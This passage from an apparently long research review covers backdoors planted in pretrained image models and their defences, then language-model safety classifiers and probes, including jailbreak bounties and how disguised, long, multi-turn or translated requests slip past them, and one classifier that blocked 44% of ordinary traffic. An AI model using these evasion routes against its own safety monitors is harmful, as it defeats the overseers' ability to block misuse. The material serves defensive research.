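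One of their tests closely resembles the hospital's situation. The victim fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals, then used it on images from a fourth. The model was 88% accurate without the trigger, but adding the trigger changed a correct answer to "no tumour" on 72% of all tumour images. Two earlier attacks did this on 58% and 63%, so the danger here doesn't depend on the new method. The new method had a much larger advantage on aerial photographs, where the attacker and the victim used different collections. It changed the answer to the attacker's chosen class on 87% of images from other classes, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack.

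The attacker has to predict the kind of task and the target class, and needs a small set of similar images. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor would work on unrelated tasks, so a compromised general model would endanger some users more than others. But an attacker could easily predict that a model will be used for fracture detection. The victims in these experiments trained on clean images, and adversarial fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor more.

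Jin and colleagues tried seven standard defences against the attack. Six either could not reliably eliminate it without a large loss of accuracy or failed once the victim fine-tuned the model. The seventh detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP models.

A defender can also check each input as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides more and more of an image and tracks the model's representation of it. A trigger dominates the model's attention until the mask covers enough of it, and then the representation changes abruptly. The method flags the image if its representations form more than one cluster. It needs no retraining, but a trigger spread thinly over the whole image might not produce as clear a change.

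### Why high robust accuracy does not rule out a backdoor

A robust classifier resists a backdoor whose trigger is a fixed pattern within the permitted radius, because that pattern is one of the changes the classifier withstands. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes this point about certified classifiers, and adds that certificates don't cover physical triggers or ones based on the content of the scene. In an X-ray, a metal marker beside the bone could be such a trigger.

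Even within the radius, robust accuracy reflects only the adversarial examples that the tester's attack can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for any task, a malicious trainer can produce a model with adversarial examples built in. In one construction, the model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. No efficient search can find these adversarial examples without the key, so PGD and AutoAttack would miss them. A certificate from randomized smoothing would still be valid for such a model, but only for small changes to the input.

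Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove even accidental backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a search of public robust ResNet-50 models for "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that nobody planted but that send many images to one class. With one search method, the pattern sent 20% of images to the target class for a model trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, and 60% for a model trained at 3.0.

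The evidence is more encouraging when the attacker can tamper only with the data. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the attacker added falsely labeled images containing a backdoor trigger to a set of handwritten digits, and the developer then trained adversarially on all of them. The backdoor worked at most 5% of the time. An honest laboratory that trains this way on untrusted web data may get similar protection, but the experiment doesn't cover a malicious laboratory that controls the training itself.

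### Copying the answers instead of the parameters

A backdoor is stored in a model's parameters, and the model's outputs on clean images may not reveal it. *AdaptGuard* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to protect a user who receives a classifier from an untrusted supplier and wants to adapt it to a new domain without labels. The user trains a separate student model to match the supplied model's outputs on the user's own images. These images contain no triggers, so the student has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. The student also trains on images attacked with PGD, at a radius that rises gradually to 4/255. The user then adapts the student with any ordinary domain adaptation method.

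The table shows accuracy on Office-Home with SHOT, a popular adaptation method. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on attacked or triggered ones.

| Attack from the supplier's side | SHOT alone | With AdaptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, 10/255 | 71.9% / 44.9% | 68.6% / 67.8% |
| Backdoor, trigger picture blended into the image | 71.1% / 30.6% | 68.1% / 51.7% |
| Backdoor, trigger pattern added to the image | 71.2% / 32.3% | 68.0% / 62.4% |

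The two parts of the method deal with different threats. On one task with office objects, copying the answers without adversarial examples raised accuracy under the blended backdoor from 4.1% to 56.7%, and the full method raised it to 61.6%. Against a universal perturbation, copying alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 74.5% to 71.8%, while the full method raised it to 83.9%.

AdaptGuard's student starts from a public ImageNet model, so the user has to trust whoever trained that model. If it contained a dormant backdoor, AdaptGuard's training might activate it. The attackers in the main experiments knew only the supplied model. An attacker who also knew about the defence could repeat the distillation on similar images and attack the resulting student.

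### Secret tokens for a fixed transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, add ten trained tokens to this sequence and keep them secret. Like the robust preprocessor described earlier, the tokens leave the base model unchanged. If $r$ stands for the tokens and $g$ for the base model, training maximises the average of

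$$\cos\big(g(r,x),\,g(x)\big)+\cos\big(g(r,x+\delta),\,g(x)\big).$$

The first term preserves a clean image's representation, and the second, like FARE's loss, pulls the attacked image's representation back to it. The developer computes $\delta$ on the original model, without the tokens. Training takes about 200 steps on batches of eight images.

The main tests used DINOv2, a widely used family of vision transformers, with a linear head for ImageNet. For the largest version, the tokens raised accuracy under 30-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.3% to 63.1% and left clean accuracy at about 85%. For the smallest version, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 31.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.5%. The attacks were milder than the 8/255 radius alone would allow, because Pulfer and colleagues also required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels, which limits the root-mean-square change to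 about 2.5 brightness levels.

Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but they prepared every attack, including those in a separate AutoAttack test, on the public base model without the tokens. The results therefore show resistance to attacks prepared that way. An attacker with the tokens could attack the protected model directly. Pulfer and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens to prepare a better attack, which by their count would take only about 6,200 gradient computations.

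The cryptographic principle that Carlini and colleagues follow allows a defense to rely on a secret key, as long as its design can be public. The tokens would work as a key if attacks prepared against one set of tokens usually failed against another, but the experiments don't test this.

### Three base models and a vote

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* presents ZePAD, a method meant to protect classifiers for many tasks with a single round of adversarial training. ZePAD combines three base models, each with its own head. The developer adversarially fine-tunes two public models that were pretrained in different ways, and trains the third model locally on clean images only.

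The three branches then vote, each with a weight proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, where $m$ is the branch's highest class probability. A branch with $m = 0.9$ therefore counts about six times as much as one with $m = 0.5$. The clean branch should be the most confident on clean images, and the robust branches on attacked images.

In the cross-task tests, the developer did the adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and then fitted heads for other datasets. The attacker prepared universal perturbations at 10/255 on one of the public models. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, averaged over eleven pretraining methods.

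| New task | Unprotected base model | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 photographs | 82.6% / 52.0% | 84.9% / 73.2% |
| Animals | 88.5% / 54.2% | 92.1% / 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% / 17.2% | 83.3% / 55.0% |
| House numbers | 66.4% / 13.1% | 77.1% / 59.5% |

"Zero sacrifice" is an overstatement, because ZePAD lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 92.9% in another set of tests. The gains in the table come partly from using three models instead of one.

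In an ablation on the animal photographs, combining three models without adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and the full method reached 74.7%. So about 60% of the improvement came from adding models that the attack did not target.

In the paper's "white-box" test, the attacker knew only the two public models as originally released, not the fine-tuned versions, the local model or the heads. Accuracy under this attack stayed high, at 80.1% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew the whole system could concentrate on the clean branch, which has no adversarial training. If that branch assigns 99% confidence to a wrong class while both robust branches assign 60% to the right one, the wrong class gets 72% of the vote. The attacker would need the local model or a good imitation of it, and the paper tests neither.

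### What the hospital can trust

The attacks on public base models are evidence about whether a base model resists a stated attack, and the results for different kinds of retraining are evidence about what survives adaptation. When an ordinary base model is adapted, its weakness survives. Robustness Tokens and ZePAD improve resistance to attackers who have only public models, and there is some evidence that ZePAD's resistance carries over to new tasks. Neither has been shown to withstand an attacker who knows the finished classifier. The hospital would have to test this itself by including its own tokens or local model in the attack.

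Among these defences, only AdaptGuard addresses flaws planted in the base model. A model with a dormant backdoor can pass inspection when the hospital downloads it and become dangerous during fine-tuning, so the hospital should check for backdoors again afterwards. The hospital still needs a reason to trust the supplier, because no test can rule out a trigger that only the supplier knows.

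## Safety classifiers built on language models

Some AI companies already build classifiers on general language models and run them on live traffic, where people try to defeat them. These classifiers check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, and block exchanges that could, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on most of the harmful questions in a field.

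An attacker may translate a request, rewrite it completely or spread it over several messages, as long as the chatbot still gives a useful answer. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 radius used for images, so guarantees that assume a fixed radius don't apply. Developers instead pay people to attack the system and count how often the attacks succeed.

### Fine-tuning a language model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method used at Anthropic. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on each topic, and other programs paraphrase them, translate them or add known jailbreak techniques. The developers then fine-tune a general language model on the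 labelled results. This resembles adversarial training, except that most of the attacks come from a prepared list instead of a search against the current classifier.

One classifier reads the user's request. A second uses a linear head to estimate, after each token (a word or part of a word), whether the full answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

The first version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model. About 183 people attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the classifiers blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them unusable.

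An improved version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of prepared jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the chatbot's own safety training. This usable version had faced only automated tests, because the 4,720 hours were spent testing the earlier classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

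Average refusal rates also hide large differences between users. The improved classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam but 26% of those in a much harder one, so a chemist's questions would be wrongly flagged far more often than most people's.

### Reusing the chatbot's own computation

A separate classifier has to process every conversation a second time. A probe avoids this by using the activations, the vectors that each layer of the chatbot computes for each token in order to write its reply. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, a linear probe estimates the probability of harm as

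$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top h_t+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The developer trains only $w$ and $b$, so this is linear probing with the chatbot as the base model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

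Training a probe to work during an answer is harder than the formula suggests, because the labels cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,L\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}} .$$

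With $\tau=1$, a point with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one.

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned classifier. It then combines the two scores. The classifier reads the request and the answer together, because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The table compares this system with three others. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

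| System | Base models | Relative running cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model a third its size | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
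| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (probe) and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the chatbot. Most of the drop in the refusal rate probably came from retraining and different thresholds rather than the new design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first generation to 0.05%, but the older design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

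The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first one in the table, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

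### Longer conversations, disguised requests and other languages

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests how probes perform when the inputs change. The probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations in a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short single prompts, but some of the test prompts contained a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

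| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
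| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is still −0.9998. Taking the highest score instead finds the harmful passage but makes false alarms more likely, because one high-scoring token is enough to trigger one. One linear probe that used the highest score missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The sliding-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest. It was about as accurate overall as the probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train.

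This solved the problem of length, but the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks. Another language model had written most of these attacks by hiding a request inside a story, with a single attempt at each. An attacker who kept trying would probably succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. These figures come from test sets, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic. Sending the uncertain cases, less than a tenth of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Google has since put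 probes based on this work into production.

Classifiers can also struggle to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well. On 70 closely matched pairs, the harmful request often scored higher than its harmless partner, but scores overlapped across pairs, so no single threshold separated harmful requests from harmless ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that safety classifiers gave noticeably different scores to paraphrases of the same text, and that extra training reduced the differences.

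Developers hope that the base model will let a classifier work in languages missing from its safety training data. *CREST* (2025) fine-tunes a multilingual model on safety examples in 13 languages and applies it to 100. A classifier may learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) builds its training data specifically to prevent this. Chat models are sometimes easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in 22 of the 61 chat model configurations it tested in ten languages. But that study measured the chatbots' own refusals, so separate classifiers may behave differently.

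### How much the base model contributes

The best controlled comparison is Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They fine-tuned five sizes of Claude 3 on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons, and tested the resulting classifiers on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Retraining only the last layer of the largest model worked about as well as fully fine-tuning a model a quarter of its size. The better linear probes performed between fine-tuned models that take 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the largest model.

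On data like the training set, the retrained last layer had a much higher loss than fully fine-tuned models with similar test results. Its advantage appeared only on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that the large model's representation was responsible. The evidence is weaker because the smaller models had also seen less text in pretraining, so size was not the only difference, and because the attackers whose prompts appear in the test were trying to defeat other classifiers.

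Sharma and colleagues also found that, with the same training data, larger base models gave more robust classifiers. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku made a better classifier straight after pretraining than after training to be helpful and harmless, probably because the later training had taught it a different idea of harm from the constitution's. A robust base model usually helped with images, but safety training is different because it teaches a model what to refuse instead of how to resist altered inputs.

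Comparisons across publicly available classifiers are less consistent. *EMBGuard* (2026) trained three base models on the same data to recognise hazards in robots' plans, and their scores ranged from 37.6 to 57.3. *TRACE* (2026) found that larger base models detected harmful content better within each family. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers and found that the smaller version beat the larger one in two families. It also found a gap of 57.2 percentage points, which it attributes to overfitting to public benchmarks or to test questions leaking into the training data.

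### Task data and adversarial training

Training data strongly affects a classifier's performance even when the base model stays the same. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) adapted one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to three different safety datasets. On ToxicChat conversations, the classifiers scored 70.4, 69.3 and 83.7 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. Each classifier did best on the test set that matched its training data. Sharma and colleagues improved robustness by more than 40% by adding synthetic examples of harmless topics, which let the classifier catch more attacks without blocking more ordinary requests.

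Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of model size and adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by adding a few tokens chosen to cause an error. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

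Adversarial training was far more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds of 1,000 examples each cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

The protection carried over only partly to new attacks. Models trained against tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt also resisted a weaker method of choosing those tokens. When the attacker inserted the tokens slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted reliably. For every model size, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could offset the increase without doubling their own.

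These results suggest that a larger base model helps a classifier generalise, but that task data and adversarial training account for most of its robustness to a particular kind of attack. None of the studies measures how much each contributes. That would require training classifiers from several base models, with and without adversarial training on the task, and testing each classifier against new attacks. Howe and colleagues come closest, but they used fairly simple tasks and automated attacks. None of the studies compares an adversarially pretrained language model with an ordinary one of the same size, so the central proposal remains untested for safety classifiers.

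### Classifiers in use

A recent method relies even more on the base model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The processed conversation is already in memory, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. The assessments improve as the models do. The test measures agreement with another classifier, so it can't count harmful conversations that both miss.

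Developers choose most of these tests themselves. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the target questions, decided what counts as a success and trained on data that outsiders can't inspect. Their choices can make a system look weaker as well as stronger. Sharma and colleagues found that their best attackers mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points without being very useful.

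The systems also change faster than anyone can test them. A probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on, so a new chatbot needs a new probe and a new round of attacks to test it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that safety classifiers can become vulnerable after fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions, much as robust image models do when adapted on clean data.

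A classifier also has to be switched on to provide any protection. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's contractors used its models for 11 months without the biological-weapons classifiers. Testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed this gap.
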